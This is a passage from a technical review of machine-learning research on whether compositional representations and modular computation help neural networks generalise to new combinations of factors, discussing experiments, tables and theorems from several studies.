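where $v_c$ is the direction that piece $c$ reads, $u_c$ is the direction it writes, and $g_c$ is 1 if its latent is active and 0 otherwise. Training minimises the error in $y$ and the SAE's own reconstruction error. Because the method compares outputs at the matrix itself, the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers, which helps with large models.

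Cao and colleagues compared ASPD with VPD and a transcoder on one weight matrix from each of three pretrained language models. In the intruder test, a language model picked the one example in five that didn't belong with a piece, so chance accuracy was 0.2. In the editing test, the researchers removed the pieces with the largest estimated effect on a chosen SAE feature. They measured how well the change was confined to that feature, relative to removing random pieces, so a score of 1 is no better than random.

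| Method | Intruder: GPT-2 small | Intruder: Gemma-2-2B | Intruder: Qwen-3-8B | Editing: GPT-2 small | Editing: Gemma-2-2B | Editing: Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

ASPD clearly beat VPD on these tests but did not always beat the transcoder. The editing test suits methods built around SAE features, even though Cao and colleagues scored it with a separately trained SAE. The intruder test gives higher scores to pieces that respond to coherent inputs, but Heap and colleagues' results are a reason not to equate coherence with learned computation.

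A stronger test used all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small and a task that researchers had already traced through the model. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". ASPD recovered pieces that match known steps of this computation, such as detecting a repeated name. Deleting one pair of pieces from an attention head's weights largely suppressed the attention pattern that the known mechanism relies on in that head. But some pieces were too coarse. One responded to any token after a name, while the known mechanism depends on picking out the token after "John".

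VPD requires that the pieces add up to the original weights and that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues left out both requirements because, in their tests, they had mixed effects on VPD and generally made the transcoder worse. Without them, the SAE's tendency to represent combinations can carry over to the weight pieces. In the factor-unit network, ASPD could use one latent and one piece for each combination of colour and shape, and reproduce the weight matrix's output exactly with a single active piece per image. It would then describe the network as processing combinations such as blue squares, when the network actually processes colour and shape separately.

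## Do compositional representations help generalisation?

If a layer represents colour and shape separately, later layers should be able to apply what they learned from blue circles and red squares to a blue square. Many researchers have therefore expected networks with compositional representations to do better on combinations held out of training. Compositional structure might be necessary for this generalisation, so that no network generalises without it, or sufficient, so that every network that has it generalises. The two might also only be correlated, for instance because varied training data improves both. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

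### Early results

Andreas looked for a correlation in a game between two networks. A speaker sees two objects, each with two attributes, and sends a short string of symbols to a listener, which has to work out the attributes of both objects. The networks share a reward of up to 1, depending on how much the listener gets right. Andreas trained 100 speaker-listener pairs from different starting weights and withheld a third of the possible object pairs from training. He then computed the tree reconstruction error (TRE) of each speaker's messages, using a composition rule that could move symbols around but not replace them.

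Codes with a lower TRE, which are more compositional, lost less reward on held-out objects (r = 0.50 between TRE and the drop in reward), but they also earned less reward overall (r = 0.57 between TRE and reward). This is partly because a speaker that always sends the same message also has a low TRE, and its reward doesn't drop on new objects because its messages carried no information about the old ones. Both correlations remained when Andreas considered only runs that earned more than 0.5 on held-out objects (r = 0.60 for the drop in reward and 0.38 for overall reward).

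A low TRE was not necessary for good generalisation. Two of the codes had TREs of 4.30 and 2.96, yet led to almost the same reward in training (0.78 and 0.75) and on held-out objects (0.61 and 0.59). The code with the higher TRE may have had structure that Andreas's composition rule could not express, so this result is evidence about only one kind of compositionality.

Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues reported in 2020 that codes that neural networks develop can generalise to new combinations regardless of their topographic similarity, if the set of inputs is rich enough. Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022) cite this finding in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*.

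Xu and colleagues trained autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, on two image datasets with known factors. They used 10% of the factor combinations for training and kept the other 90% for testing. Some of the autoencoders had a training penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. Others had to compress each image into a string of symbols, much like the speaker in Andreas's game. They then froze the networks and trained linear readouts to recover each factor, using 100 to 1,000 labelled images.

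None of the four disentanglement scores tested correlated positively with performance on new combinations. For topographic similarity, the rank correlation was below 0.5. A stronger penalty generally raised the disentanglement scores but made generalisation worse, and networks with no penalty usually did best. Since the penalty also restricts how much information passes through the compressed layer, lost information may explain the decline better than disentanglement does. The networks that used symbols generalised best, but only when the readout took its input from a layer that had already processed the message. A linear readout of the message itself did poorly.

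In 2021, Montero and colleagues tested how well disentangling autoencoders reconstructed images of held-out combinations, which they chose by hand so that some tests were harder than others. They concluded that the ability to compose new combinations can be largely independent of disentanglement, according to Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*.

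### Starting from perfect disentanglement

An autoencoder that fails on new combinations may never have learned a fully disentangled representation. Liang and colleagues ruled out this explanation by giving their network a fully disentangled input, the coordinates $x$ and $y$. The network had to draw an $N \times N$ greyscale image of a single blurred spot, called a Gaussian bump, at that position. They excluded from training all bumps centred in a large square in the middle of the image. Every value of $x$ and $y$ still occurred in training, so the central positions were new combinations of familiar values. In other runs, the held-out region was a corner.

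The researchers always represented the two coordinates in separate units, but varied how those units encoded them. In one version each value had its own unit, in another each coordinate activated a small group of neighbouring units, and in a third a single unit's activation rose with the coordinate. With every encoding, the networks failed to generalise to the held-out region. Some drew a reasonable bump just inside it, where the bump overlapped with ones seen in training, but further in they drew several bumps at once.

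These bumps were not in random places. They lined up with the correct $x$ or the correct $y$, and the whole output was close to a sum of two others:

$$D(x,y) \approx D(x,\bar{y}) + D(\bar{x},y)$$

Here $D$ is the image the network generates, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages of the input codes over the training images. The first term therefore looks like a blend of training images with the right $x$, and the second like a blend of training images with the right $y$. The network used the two coordinates separately, but it superposed memorised images instead of drawing one bump where the coordinates meet.

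To see what happened to the disentangled input on the way to the image, Liang and colleagues computed a factorisation score at each layer. Let $J$ contain the changes in the layer's activations when $x$ or $y$ changes slightly, and let $g = J^\top J$. The entries $g_{xx}$ and $g_{yy}$ are then the squared lengths of the two changes, and $g_{xy}$ is their dot product. The score is

$$F(x,y) = 1 - \frac{|g_{xy}|}{|g_{xx}| + |g_{yy}|}$$

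The score is 1 when the two changes are at right angles and falls to its minimum of 1/2 when they are parallel and equally long. It declined gradually from layer to layer with both input codes tested. The decline was sharper in shallow networks that received each coordinate in a single unit, probably because those networks had to expand two numbers into a whole image in only a few steps.

The score measures whether the changes are orthogonal, not whether the representation is additive. A correct image of a bump scores 1 away from the edges, because shifting the bump sideways and shifting it upwards alter the pixels in orthogonal ways, but the image is not the sum of an $x$ part and a $y$ part. The task therefore doesn't require a low score, and a high score at some layer wouldn't show that the representation there is additive.

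Liang and colleagues attribute the mixing to the gap in the training data. The training images form a surface with a hole in it, and the layers have to warp the intact grid of inputs to fit that surface. They measured strong distortion in the held-out region, as this account predicts. But they also saw superposition when a network had to interpolate or extrapolate the rotation of a digit, which involves only one factor. Some of the failure may therefore come from how networks memorise in general, rather than from difficulty combining factors.

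### Drawing the factors separately

Liang and colleagues made the bump networks generalise by changing the architecture and adding two penalties. In the new architecture, each value of $x$ and each value of $y$ had its own learned $N \times N$ pattern, laid out like the image, and later layers combined the patterns. Without the penalties, these networks had the lowest error on familiar positions but the highest on held-out ones. One penalty pushed each pattern towards low rank, meaning that a few row and column profiles multiplied together could reproduce it. The other discouraged profiles that singled out individual positions. The patterns then turned into stripes, with the pattern for $x = 14$ marking one line of the image. The penalty on the profiles accounted for most of the improvement on held-out positions but raised the error on familiar ones. Both penalties together gave the lowest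 error on held-out positions, and the method also worked when the held-out region was a corner.

The second change was to the data. The researchers trained an ordinary network on images of single stripes, each showing one coordinate and leaving the other unspecified. A network that had seen only stripes drew a cross at held-out positions, with one stripe for each coordinate. After also training on some bumps outside the held-out region, it drew only the intersection. To place bumps correctly 90% of the time, a network trained on stripes and bumps needed only about $9N$ images, while the number needed with bumps alone grew with $N^3$.

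So even a perfectly disentangled representation is not sufficient for generalisation. The bump network is an example of the case Vegner and colleagues described, in which a sound representation feeds into a component that doesn't use it systematically. It is less clear how far the remedies extend, because both rely on each coordinate having its own obvious picture, a stripe, in the output image. The shape of a figure has no obvious equivalent, since nobody can draw a shape without giving it some colour.

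### The additivity theorem

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, explain mathematically why good representations can fail. They study kernel models, which keep a representation $\phi$ fixed and train only a linear readout. The output for any input is then a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples $x_i$:

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i), \qquad K(x, x_i) = \phi(x) \cdot \phi(x_i)$$

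Lippl and Stachenfeld call a representation compositionally structured if the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many factors they share. A blue square must be as similar to a blue circle as to a red square. A layer with one unit for each colour and one for each shape meets this condition, but so does a conjunctive code, in which inputs that share only some factors are no more similar than inputs that share none.

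For two factors the theorem takes only a few steps. Let $\kappa_0$ be the similarity of inputs that share neither factor and $\kappa_1$ the similarity of inputs that share one. No training example shares both factors with a held-out combination $(z_1, z_2)$, so every term in the sum contains either $\kappa_0$ or $\kappa_1$, and

$$f(z_1, z_2) = \kappa_0 \sum_i a_i \;+\; (\kappa_1 - \kappa_0) \sum_{i \text{ with } z_1} a_i \;+\; (\kappa_1 - \kappa_0) \sum_{i \text{ with } z_2} a_i$$

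The first term is a constant, the second depends only on $z_1$, and the third depends only on $z_2$. So on held-out combinations, the model can only add a value for one factor to a value for the other. On training combinations, an extra term for the full match lets the model fit any training data. With three or more factors, the model can also add values for smaller combinations that it saw in training, such as "large and blue" when the held-out combination is a large blue square.

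This permits symbolic addition, where each input consists of two symbols with hidden values and the target is the sum of those values. A model that has inferred each symbol's value from some pairs can add new pairs.

It rules out transitive equivalence. Suppose that items A, B and C belong to one class and D, E and F to another, and that the model must give a positive output when two items match and a negative one when they don't. Someone who knows that A matches B and B matches C can infer that A matches C. But if the pairs AC, DF, AF and DC are all held out, an additive model would need

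$$f_1(A)+f_2(C) > 0, \quad f_1(D)+f_2(F) > 0, \quad f_1(A)+f_2(F) < 0, \quad f_1(D)+f_2(C) < 0$$

The first two sums and the last two add up to the same total, which can't be both positive and negative.

The same obstacle arises with the coloured shapes if the task is to decide whether a figure belongs to the pair {red circle, blue square}. Let 1 mean yes and −1 mean no. An additive model that fits the red circle, red square and blue circle must give the blue square −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, a confident no when the correct answer is yes, even though the representation is perfectly compositional. The model can still name the colour, because that answer depends on only one factor.

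Drawing a bump is also non-additive, because a pixel should be dark only if both coordinates match. The superposed images that Liang and colleagues found have the form the theorem predicts, a function of $x$ plus a function of $y$. Their networks learned their own features, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but it makes the failure less surprising.

### Failures on tasks that are additive

A kernel model can also fail on tasks that it could solve. Lippl and Stachenfeld identify two ways in which this happens.

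They call one of them memorisation leak. For example, suppose a layer has a unit for each colour, each shape and each combination, all of which output 1 when active, and a readout is trained to give 1 for blue and −1 for red on the three familiar images. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest weights that fit, which spread the score for the blue circle over the blue unit and the blue-circle unit. Because the blue-circle unit is inactive for a blue square, the blue square scores only 2/7. That still identifies the colour correctly, but it is closer to zero than the score of 1 it would get without the combination units.

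When the output is a quantity, this shrinkage is an error. Suppose the training set for symbolic addition contains every pair with at least one of $p$ chosen symbols. Provided that the hidden values average zero, both overall and among the chosen symbols, the model multiplies the correct sum by

$$m = \frac{pS}{1+(p-2)S}$$

where $S$ measures how strongly the layer represents single factors. It is 1/2 if the layer represents no combinations at all, which makes $m$ equal to 1. With $S = 0.4$, $m$ is 0.67 for one chosen symbol and 0.89 for four. Depth makes matters worse in networks with random weights and ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. As such a network gets deeper, its representation approaches a purely conjunctive code.

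The other failure is shortcut bias. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's task, a context signal specifies which of two features decides the answer, and each feature belongs to category 1 or category 2. The hardest version holds out every case in which the first feature is in category 2 and the second is in category 1. In the remaining data, the right answer is "category 1" two thirds of the time in the first context and "category 2" two thirds of the time in the second. A model can therefore answer from the context alone and memorise the exceptions, but this strategy gets every held-out case wrong. Kernel models scored either 100% or 0%, depending on the representation, and most representations succeeded once the researchers held out fewer combinations.

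Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained ordinary deep networks on pairs of digits or photographs. On symbolic addition, the networks' predictions for new pairs were compressed towards zero. The compression was weaker when the two digits were further apart, which made the internal code less conjunctive, and when the training set covered more pairs. On the hardest context task, all three kinds of network did worse than chance. These experiments covered only tasks that an additive model can solve in principle, so they don't show that deep networks can't learn transitive equivalence. Lippl and Stachenfeld expect that other learning mechanisms could overcome the theorem's limits.

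### Structure and accuracy rise together

In the experiments described so far, the researchers fixed the representation or built its structure in. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) examined when image networks develop additive structure by themselves. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch to name two factors, such as the colour and identity of a digit. Each factor had $n$ values, and each value appeared with $k$ of the other factor's $n$ values.

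With three values and two combinations per value, the networks were almost perfect on familiar combinations, but accuracy at naming digits fell by about 78% on new ones. More images of the same combinations hardly helped. With one combination per value, accuracy still fell by 60 to 80% even with four times as many training images. Adding combinations, or adding new values together with their combinations, improved generalisation considerably.

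The representations changed along with the accuracy. When training included fewer than 10% of the combinations, even a readout trained on every combination recovered the factors with less than 80% accuracy. When training included 25% to 75% of them, such a readout was perfect, but the network's own accuracy on unseen combinations was only 60 to 80%. When training included more than 75%, the additive fit $R^2$ exceeded 0.8, the directions for the two factors were nearly orthogonal, and accuracy on unseen combinations passed 90% on most datasets. A layer can therefore contain all the information about both factors without arranging it in a way that generalises.

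Uselis and colleagues chose each network's best checkpoint by its accuracy on the test combinations, so these figures are optimistic. The experiment also doesn't establish whether additive structure causes generalisation. Training on more combinations produced both more structure and better answers, but it also left fewer and easier combinations unseen. Diverse data may lead to generalisation by producing additive structure, or it may produce the two separately.

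Compositional structure is provably enough for generalisation under ideal conditions. If a representation is exactly additive, and its factor vectors are as independent as additivity allows, then two combinations per value are enough to train a linear readout that correctly identifies both factors in every other combination. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 combinations out of 100. The training combinations also need to link all the values. If five of the colours occurred only with five of the shapes, and the other five colours only with the other shapes, the data would not determine whether the readout should separate the two groups of colours by colour or by shape.

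This result is compatible with the failures above. Naming a factor is an additive task, the readout is linear, and the vectors are independent, which prevents the crowding that could cause readout errors. When the researchers applied the same procedure to large pretrained models, including CLIP and DINOv2, accuracy passed 90% on some factors, but no model was perfect.

### When is additive structure necessary?

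In 2026, Uselis and colleagues turned the question round and asked what must be true of a representation that does generalise. They set out three requirements for a fixed encoder whose readout may be trained on different sets of combinations:

- Divisibility means that the readout can express every combination of answers.
- Transferability means that a readout trained on any permitted set of combinations is correct on all of them.
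- Stability means that readouts trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to each factor's values, on any input.

They prove that an encoder meeting these requirements must represent each combination as a sum of factor vectors. The change in the representation from one colour to the other must also be at right angles to the change from one shape to the other. In the same setting, additive and orthogonal factors are also sufficient to meet the requirements. The representation must have at least as many dimensions as there are factors.

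The proof assumes that the readout is linear, apart from a constant, and that gradient descent trains it on the logistic cross-entropy loss. This procedure is known to approach the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, and the proof uses the geometry of that boundary. Each factor must have two values. The permitted training sets are either all sets with one more than half of the combinations, or all sets made of one combination plus those that differ from it in exactly one factor. With two colours and two shapes, both rules permit any three of the four images.

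An additive code may not generalise reliably if it isn't orthogonal. Suppose that blue adds (1,0) to the representation and square adds (1,1), so that the red circle is at (0,0), the red square at (1,1), the blue circle at (1,0) and the blue square at (2,1). A maximum-margin colour readout trained on everything except the blue square classifies the blue square correctly. If we hold out the red square instead, the boundary between red and blue is the line where the first coordinate is 1/2, and the readout misclassifies the red square as blue. Whether such a code passes a generalisation test can therefore depend on which combination we hold out.

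Exact additivity follows from an equally strict requirement, stability, which means that readouts from every permitted training set must agree in their probabilities as well as their answers. Correct answers alone don't require additivity, because a linear readout only needs a combination to fall on the correct side of each boundary. For example, suppose the factor code places the images at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and the blue square is moved from (1,1) to (3,5). The representation is no longer additive, but a readout trained on the other three images still puts both boundaries at 1/2 and classifies the blue square correctly. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation and suggest relaxing it in future work.

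The proof also applies only to the last representation before the final linear step. Any nonlinear layers in the readout count as part of the encoder, and earlier layers could have a quite different structure. The theory does not describe ordinary training, in which the encoder learns from one dataset and changes along with the readout. The proof shows that additive, orthogonal structure is necessary for an ideal kind of generalisation from a fixed representation, but not that every network which names a blue square correctly must have that structure.

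Pretrained models fall between the ideal and a random network. Uselis and colleagues tested their linear readouts for the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models on combinations the readouts had not been trained on. On all three datasets, models with a higher $R^2$ were more accurate on the unseen combinations, and a network with random weights was near the bottom on both measures. This association held for training sets of many sizes. The average cosine similarity between the directions of different factors was about 0.1 in the pretrained models, compared with 0.32 in the random network.

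These are correlations across models that also differ in size, data and training method, so a model may score higher on both measures just because it is better overall. The two measures are also not fully independent, because the researchers used the same readouts to measure accuracy and to determine the directions in which they computed $R^2$.

### Homomorphism error

To find out whether structure improves generalisation, researchers can change the structure and see what happens. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, tried this with small transformers that translate commands such as "jump twice then look" into sequences of actions. Their measure, homomorphism error (HE), resembles TRE, but it takes the vectors for the parts from the network and fits the rule that combines them. For a given layer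 it is

$$\text{HE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(a,b)} d\big(r(ab),\; r(a) * r(b)\big)$$

where the sum runs over $n$ pairs of parts, $ab$ is the expression that combines $a$ and $b$, $r$ gives the layer's representation, $*$ is the fitted rule and $d$ is a distance such as the mean squared error. An and Du averaged the results for three kinds of rule: a linear map, a bilinear map and a small neural network. They measured HE separately for modifiers, such as "twice", and for commands joined by "then".

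They inserted up to 15 kinds of meaningless word at random places in the training commands and tested the networks on clean commands. As the noise increased, modifier HE rose from about 0.002 to 0.012 and accuracy fell from about 47% to 42%. A curve fitted to the averages for each noise level accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy, but accuracy varied by only about five percentage points, and noise could have affected HE and accuracy independently. The test commands contained 5 to 12 actions, whereas the training commands had at most two, so the networks had to handle unfamiliar lengths as well as new combinations.

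An and Du's intervention is better evidence. They retrained the networks with an added penalty on modifier HE, using the same random seeds and noise levels. The penalty lowered HE (p = 0.00011) and raised accuracy on the test commands (p = 0.023). This suggests the penalty helped, but they compared it only with no penalty, so another auxiliary objective might have helped as much.

The penalty also does not seem to measure compositional structure. In An and Du's formulas, the target vector for "jump twice" is the average of the vectors for "jump" and "twice", and the fitted rule receives those same two vectors. A linear map can compute an average exactly, whatever the network has learned, so any remaining error would reflect the scale of the activations or how well the rule was fitted. Even if the accuracy gain is real, it may not be due to more compositional representations.

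### Representing objects separately

Another kind of structured representation, for scenes with several objects, gives each object its own vector, called a slot. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) tested slots on questions about computer-generated scenes in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*. In CLEVRTex, one of their three visual worlds, shape, size and material combine into 192 possible objects. They reserved 20% of these objects for testing and trained on 80% (easy), 40% (medium) or 20% (hard).

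The experiment compared DINOv2, which represents an image as a grid of 256 vectors, with a version that compresses the grid into seven slots. A small or a larger transformer then had to answer a question about the image using one of these representations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for scenes made of held-out objects in CLEVRTex.

| Representation and question-answering network | Easy | Medium | Hard |
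|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, small network | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Slots, small network | 76.5 | 71.1 | 55.6 |
| Grid, larger network | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| Slots, larger network | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |

Slots helped the small network at every level, by up to 12.3 points. The larger network did better with the grid on the easy split and about equally well with either representation on the hard split. The differences were smaller in the other two worlds. Slots also needed fewer training images and less computation. Compressing the grid to seven vectors by other methods did not bring the same benefit, so the small size of slots doesn't explain their advantage.

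Kapl and colleagues also trained a network on the true properties of every object, a representation that no image encoder could improve on. It answered questions about familiar objects almost perfectly. On held-out objects in CLEVRTex, it still scored close to 100% after training on the easy split, but less than 80% after training on the hard one. As in the bump task, perfect information about the factors was not enough on its own, and here accuracy also depended heavily on the range of combinations in training.

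The slots' advantage is harder to interpret as evidence about compositional representations of properties. Slots separate objects from one another, but the held-out combinations are of shape, size and material within a single object. The design does not require a slot to represent those properties separately, so a slot could use a conjunctive code for each kind of object. Slots may help mainly by making it easier for a small network to find the object that a question is about.

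## Does modular computation help generalisation?

In the bump task and the object scenes, networks had perfect information about every factor and still failed on some new combinations, so the failures must be partly due to how networks use a representation. Modular computation might help. Lepori and colleagues found separate subnetworks for separate subtasks, but did not establish how these subnetworks relate to generalisation.

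Whether modular computation helps generalisation depends on what "modular" means. It can mean separation, where different subtasks use different parts of the network, which a double dissociation detects. It can also mean reuse, where the same subtask uses the same part in every context.

Suppose a network has one part that names the colours of circles, another that names the colours of squares, and a third that names shapes. This network would show a double dissociation between colour and shape. But if it trains on the red circle, the red square and the blue circle, the part for the colours of squares gets no blue examples, so it will probably label the blue square red. A network with a single part for colour can learn blue from the circle and apply it to the square.

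Learning a separate copy of a computation for each context doesn't harm generalisation if each copy is trained on examples of every kind of input it will receive. A network needs to reuse the same computation across contexts when one context lacks examples that another has, as happens when a combination is held out of training.

### The same sum learned twice

*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) used learned weight masks to look for both properties in ordinary networks. In one experiment, a network received two numbers below 100 and a signal indicating whether to add or multiply them, and had to output the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units. In another, a network had to calculate two sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, each with its own input and output units. The numbers came from the same range, so a single adder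 could compute both. The feedforward network received one pair at a time, since it can't use the same units for two sums at once.

The researchers trained ten networks of each kind and located the subnetwork of weights needed for each subtask. Running alone, each subnetwork scored 100% on its own subtask and at most 3% on the other. The table shows the accuracy after they removed a subnetwork. Each cell gives the percentage for the first subtask and then the second. Guessing would score 1%.

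| Network and subtasks | Without the first subtask's weights | Without the second subtask's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, addition and multiplication | 13, 69 | 20, 17 |
| LSTM, addition and multiplication | 2, 6 | 1, 2 |
| Feedforward, two sums | 20, 94 | 92, 21 |
| LSTM, two sums | 2, 100 | 99, 2 |

Csordás and colleagues conclude that networks tend to specialise weights for different operations but not to reuse them when an operation is repeated. The removal results support the claim about reuse better than the one about specialisation. The two sums could have used all the same weights, yet they are almost independent. Addition and multiplication depend on many of the same weights, especially in the input and output layers, so removing either subnetwork damages both operations.

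If we apply the double dissociation index from earlier to these averages, the feedforward network scores about 0.71 for the two sums and 0.03 for addition and multiplication. So the index is much higher for the two sums, where one shared part would have been better, than for addition and multiplication, where separate parts would have made sense. Researchers therefore can't take a high index as a sign of good generalisation without checking whether the two subtasks are really different.

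Some of the separation between the sums comes from their separate inputs and outputs, but it extends into the hidden layers. The researchers tested this by keeping the input and output weights needed for both sums and removing one sum's weights only from the hidden layers. The feedforward network then scored 7 or 8% on that sum and about 62% on the other. When they left the input and output layers completely unmasked, accuracy was around 90% on both sums, which suggests that the network contained spare adders. They have no explanation for this.

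The masks can detect reuse. Csordás and colleagues edited a trained network so that its hidden layers received both pairs of numbers in the same form, and the masks then shared nearly all their hidden weights.

They suggest that ordinary networks fail to reuse parts because routing is hard. To use one adder for both sums, a network must bring each pair of numbers to it in the same form and send each result to the right place. The weights that move the information also transform it, and training doesn't push the network to deliver both pairs in a common form. If this is right, reuse depends partly on the representation, because a shared part needs inputs from different contexts to be represented similarly.

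The same thing happened when a network learned to recognise handwritten digits under a series of random pixel rearrangements. Only the first layer had to change each time, to undo the rearrangement, yet less than 20% of the weights were shared until the network began to run out of free ones. Sharing in later layers rose considerably when the researchers started each new mask with a strong preference for old weights, so the network could have reused more weights all along.

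### Commands and school mathematics

The arithmetic networks were trained on examples of everything they needed, so learning addition twice did not reduce their accuracy. To test new combinations, Csordás and colleagues used SCAN, a dataset of commands, like An and Du's, that the network must translate into actions. In one version of the test, "jump" appears in training only by itself, and the network is tested on commands that combine it with other words. Another version trains on short sequences and tests on long ones.

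Networks usually do badly on these tests. A network might fail because it learned a general rule for "twice" but didn't recognise that "jump" belongs with the other verbs, or because it never learned a general rule, only patterns that specify when to output each action.

To distinguish these explanations, the researchers first trained an LSTM and a transformer on examples drawn from the whole dataset, so both learned to use "jump" in combination. They then froze the weights and found the subset of weights needed for the training commands of a harder split. If the network used the same weights for "twice" with every verb, this subset should also work on the held-out commands. But accuracy on those commands fell sharply. In the LSTM, almost half of the output weights for the jump action were missing from the subset found when "jump" appeared only by itself. The remaining weights still did much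 better on the held-out commands than a network trained only on the harder split.

They repeated the test with a transformer on five kinds of mathematics problem, including differentiation, sorting and linear equations. The network trained on easy, medium and hard examples, but the mask trained only on easy ones. The masked network consistently did worse than the full network on hard problems, although easy and hard problems follow the same rules. The size of the drop is difficult to interpret, because the hard sets also contain some easy problems.

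However, a mask could find a shortcut that the full network doesn't normally rely on. Suppose the network has a general rule for "twice" and some patterns that need fewer weights and happen to cover the training commands. The sparsity penalty may then lead the mask to discard the rule and keep the patterns. Csordás and colleagues partly address this by masking only the early or only the late layers. If the mask had created a new computation, the masked layers should not work well with the unmasked ones. Accuracy fell only slightly in nearly every case, including for a transformer trained on SCAN. The exception was a large feedforward network on the two-sum task, though a smaller version of it had only a slight drop.

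These experiments found little reuse of parts in networks of a kind known to generalise badly. That fits the idea that reuse matters, but none of the experiments varied how much a network reused its parts, so they don't show that more reuse would have helped. Testing that requires comparing networks that differ in modularity but are otherwise as similar as possible.

### How clean must the division be?

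The simplest way to make this comparison is to build the modules in. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, did so with linear networks, whose learning they could describe with exact equations. They also defined a family of datasets in which every object comes with two kinds of information. The input for object $i$ is

$$x_i = \big(\omega_i,\; r e_i, \dots, r e_i\big)$$

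Here $\omega_i$ lists object $i$'s $n_x$ features as +1 or −1, for example large or small, square or circle, red or blue. The vector $e_i$ is the object's identifier, with a 1 in that object's position and zeros elsewhere. The input contains $k_x$ copies of the identifier, multiplied by a strength $r$. The target output has the same form, with some of the features and $k_y$ copies of the identifier. There is one object for each combination of features, so there are $2^{n_x}$ objects.

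A network can therefore work out an object's colour from its colour feature or look it up from the identifier. Both methods fit the training data, but a new object's identifier contains no information about its colour.

Jarvis and colleagues express the difference in terms of rank, the number of independent patterns in the data. Three features give eight objects. Each object has its own identifier, so the full data have rank 8, and a network has to see all eight objects to learn the full mapping. The features alone have rank 3, so three objects are enough unless two of them are exact opposites, such as a large red square and a small blue circle. A random set of three objects avoids this 57% of the time, and a random set of four contains three suitable objects 91% of the time. Jarvis and colleagues define systematic generalisation as finding this lower-rank part of the data and learning it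 separately from the rest.

They prove that a fully connected linear network trained by gradient descent never does this completely, for any dataset in the family. The identifiers correlate perfectly with the features in the training data, and gradient descent puts some weight on every input that helps. After training on all the objects, the share of each feature output that comes from the identifiers is

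$$\frac{k_x r^2}{k_x r^2 + 2^{n_x}}$$

With three features and one identifier of strength 1, the share is one ninth. An object held out of training lacks this contribution, which is essentially Lippl and Stachenfeld's memorisation leak.

Giving the feature outputs their own hidden layer doesn't make the mapping fully systematic if that layer still receives the identifiers. The formula doesn't contain $k_y$, so the share taken from the identifiers stays the same however the outputs are divided. The mapping becomes fully systematic only when one module both receives and produces the features, while another handles the identifiers. If any identifier outputs are grouped with the feature outputs, the proof of failure applies again.

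Separating inputs therefore matters because it enforces reuse. A colour module that receives no information about which object is present must process blue the same way for every object. In the opening example, the network had separate parts for colours and shapes, but its colour parts could still respond to shape.

Jarvis and colleagues set a strict standard, but a network can miss it and still give right answers, because a slightly weakened output still has the right sign. The theorem shows that fully connected networks let irrelevant information in. How much harm this does depends on how strong that information is and how many objects the training data contain.

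They also tested a nonlinear image network. Each image showed three handwritten digits side by side. The network had to name each digit and also identify the whole number, from 0 to 999, with one of 1,000 output units. One version shared its layers between the two tasks. The other had two parallel sets of layers, each with half as many filters. Across ten runs, only the digit outputs of the divided network reached low error on both training and test images. In the shared network, learning of the individual digits was held back until the error on whole numbers had fallen.

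Both halves of the divided network received the whole image, so this experiment tested only the effect of dividing the outputs. It is good evidence that learning 1,000 unrelated labels can interfere with learning a reusable rule. It doesn't test whether each digit needs its own module, because a single set of layers processed all three digits.

### Can learning find the division?

A designer can separate features from identifiers only by knowing which is which. In 2022, Sarthak Mittal and colleagues used synthetic data with known rules to test whether modular networks can find the right division themselves. Networks that were told which module should handle which rule did better than networks that had to learn the assignment. Jarvis and colleagues cite this work as evidence that learning the right modularity remains difficult.

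Simon Schug and colleagues reported a more hopeful result in 2023. They generated tasks with a teacher network that mixed its modules in different proportions, and trained a student network with the same kind of structure. They proved that the student can recover the teacher's modules, up to a linear transformation, without seeing an exponential number of mixtures. The training tasks must include every module and link them all, much as the colours and shapes had to be linked for the additive readout in the previous section. The designer still has to give the student its modular structure, but the student learns the content of each module from the tasks.

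Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, tried to get modules to form in a fully connected network trained to compute four unrelated functions, each of a single input. During training they added noise to the activation $h$ of each hidden unit, with a variance proportional to $|h|^\alpha$. When the variance was the same for every unit ($\alpha = 0$), the network mixed the four inputs. When it grew with the activation ($\alpha = 1$, as in some biological neurons, or $\alpha = 2$), the connections separated into four bundles.

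A penalty without any noise had the same effect:

$$L_{WA} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i,j} W_{\ell,ij}^2\, |h_{\ell,j}|^{\alpha}$$

Here $W_{\ell,ij}$ is the weight from unit $j$ in layer $\ell$ to unit $i$ in the next layer. The penalty is largest for strong connections from highly active units. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises only the squared weights, produced no modules, because mixing the inputs doesn't make the weights larger overall.

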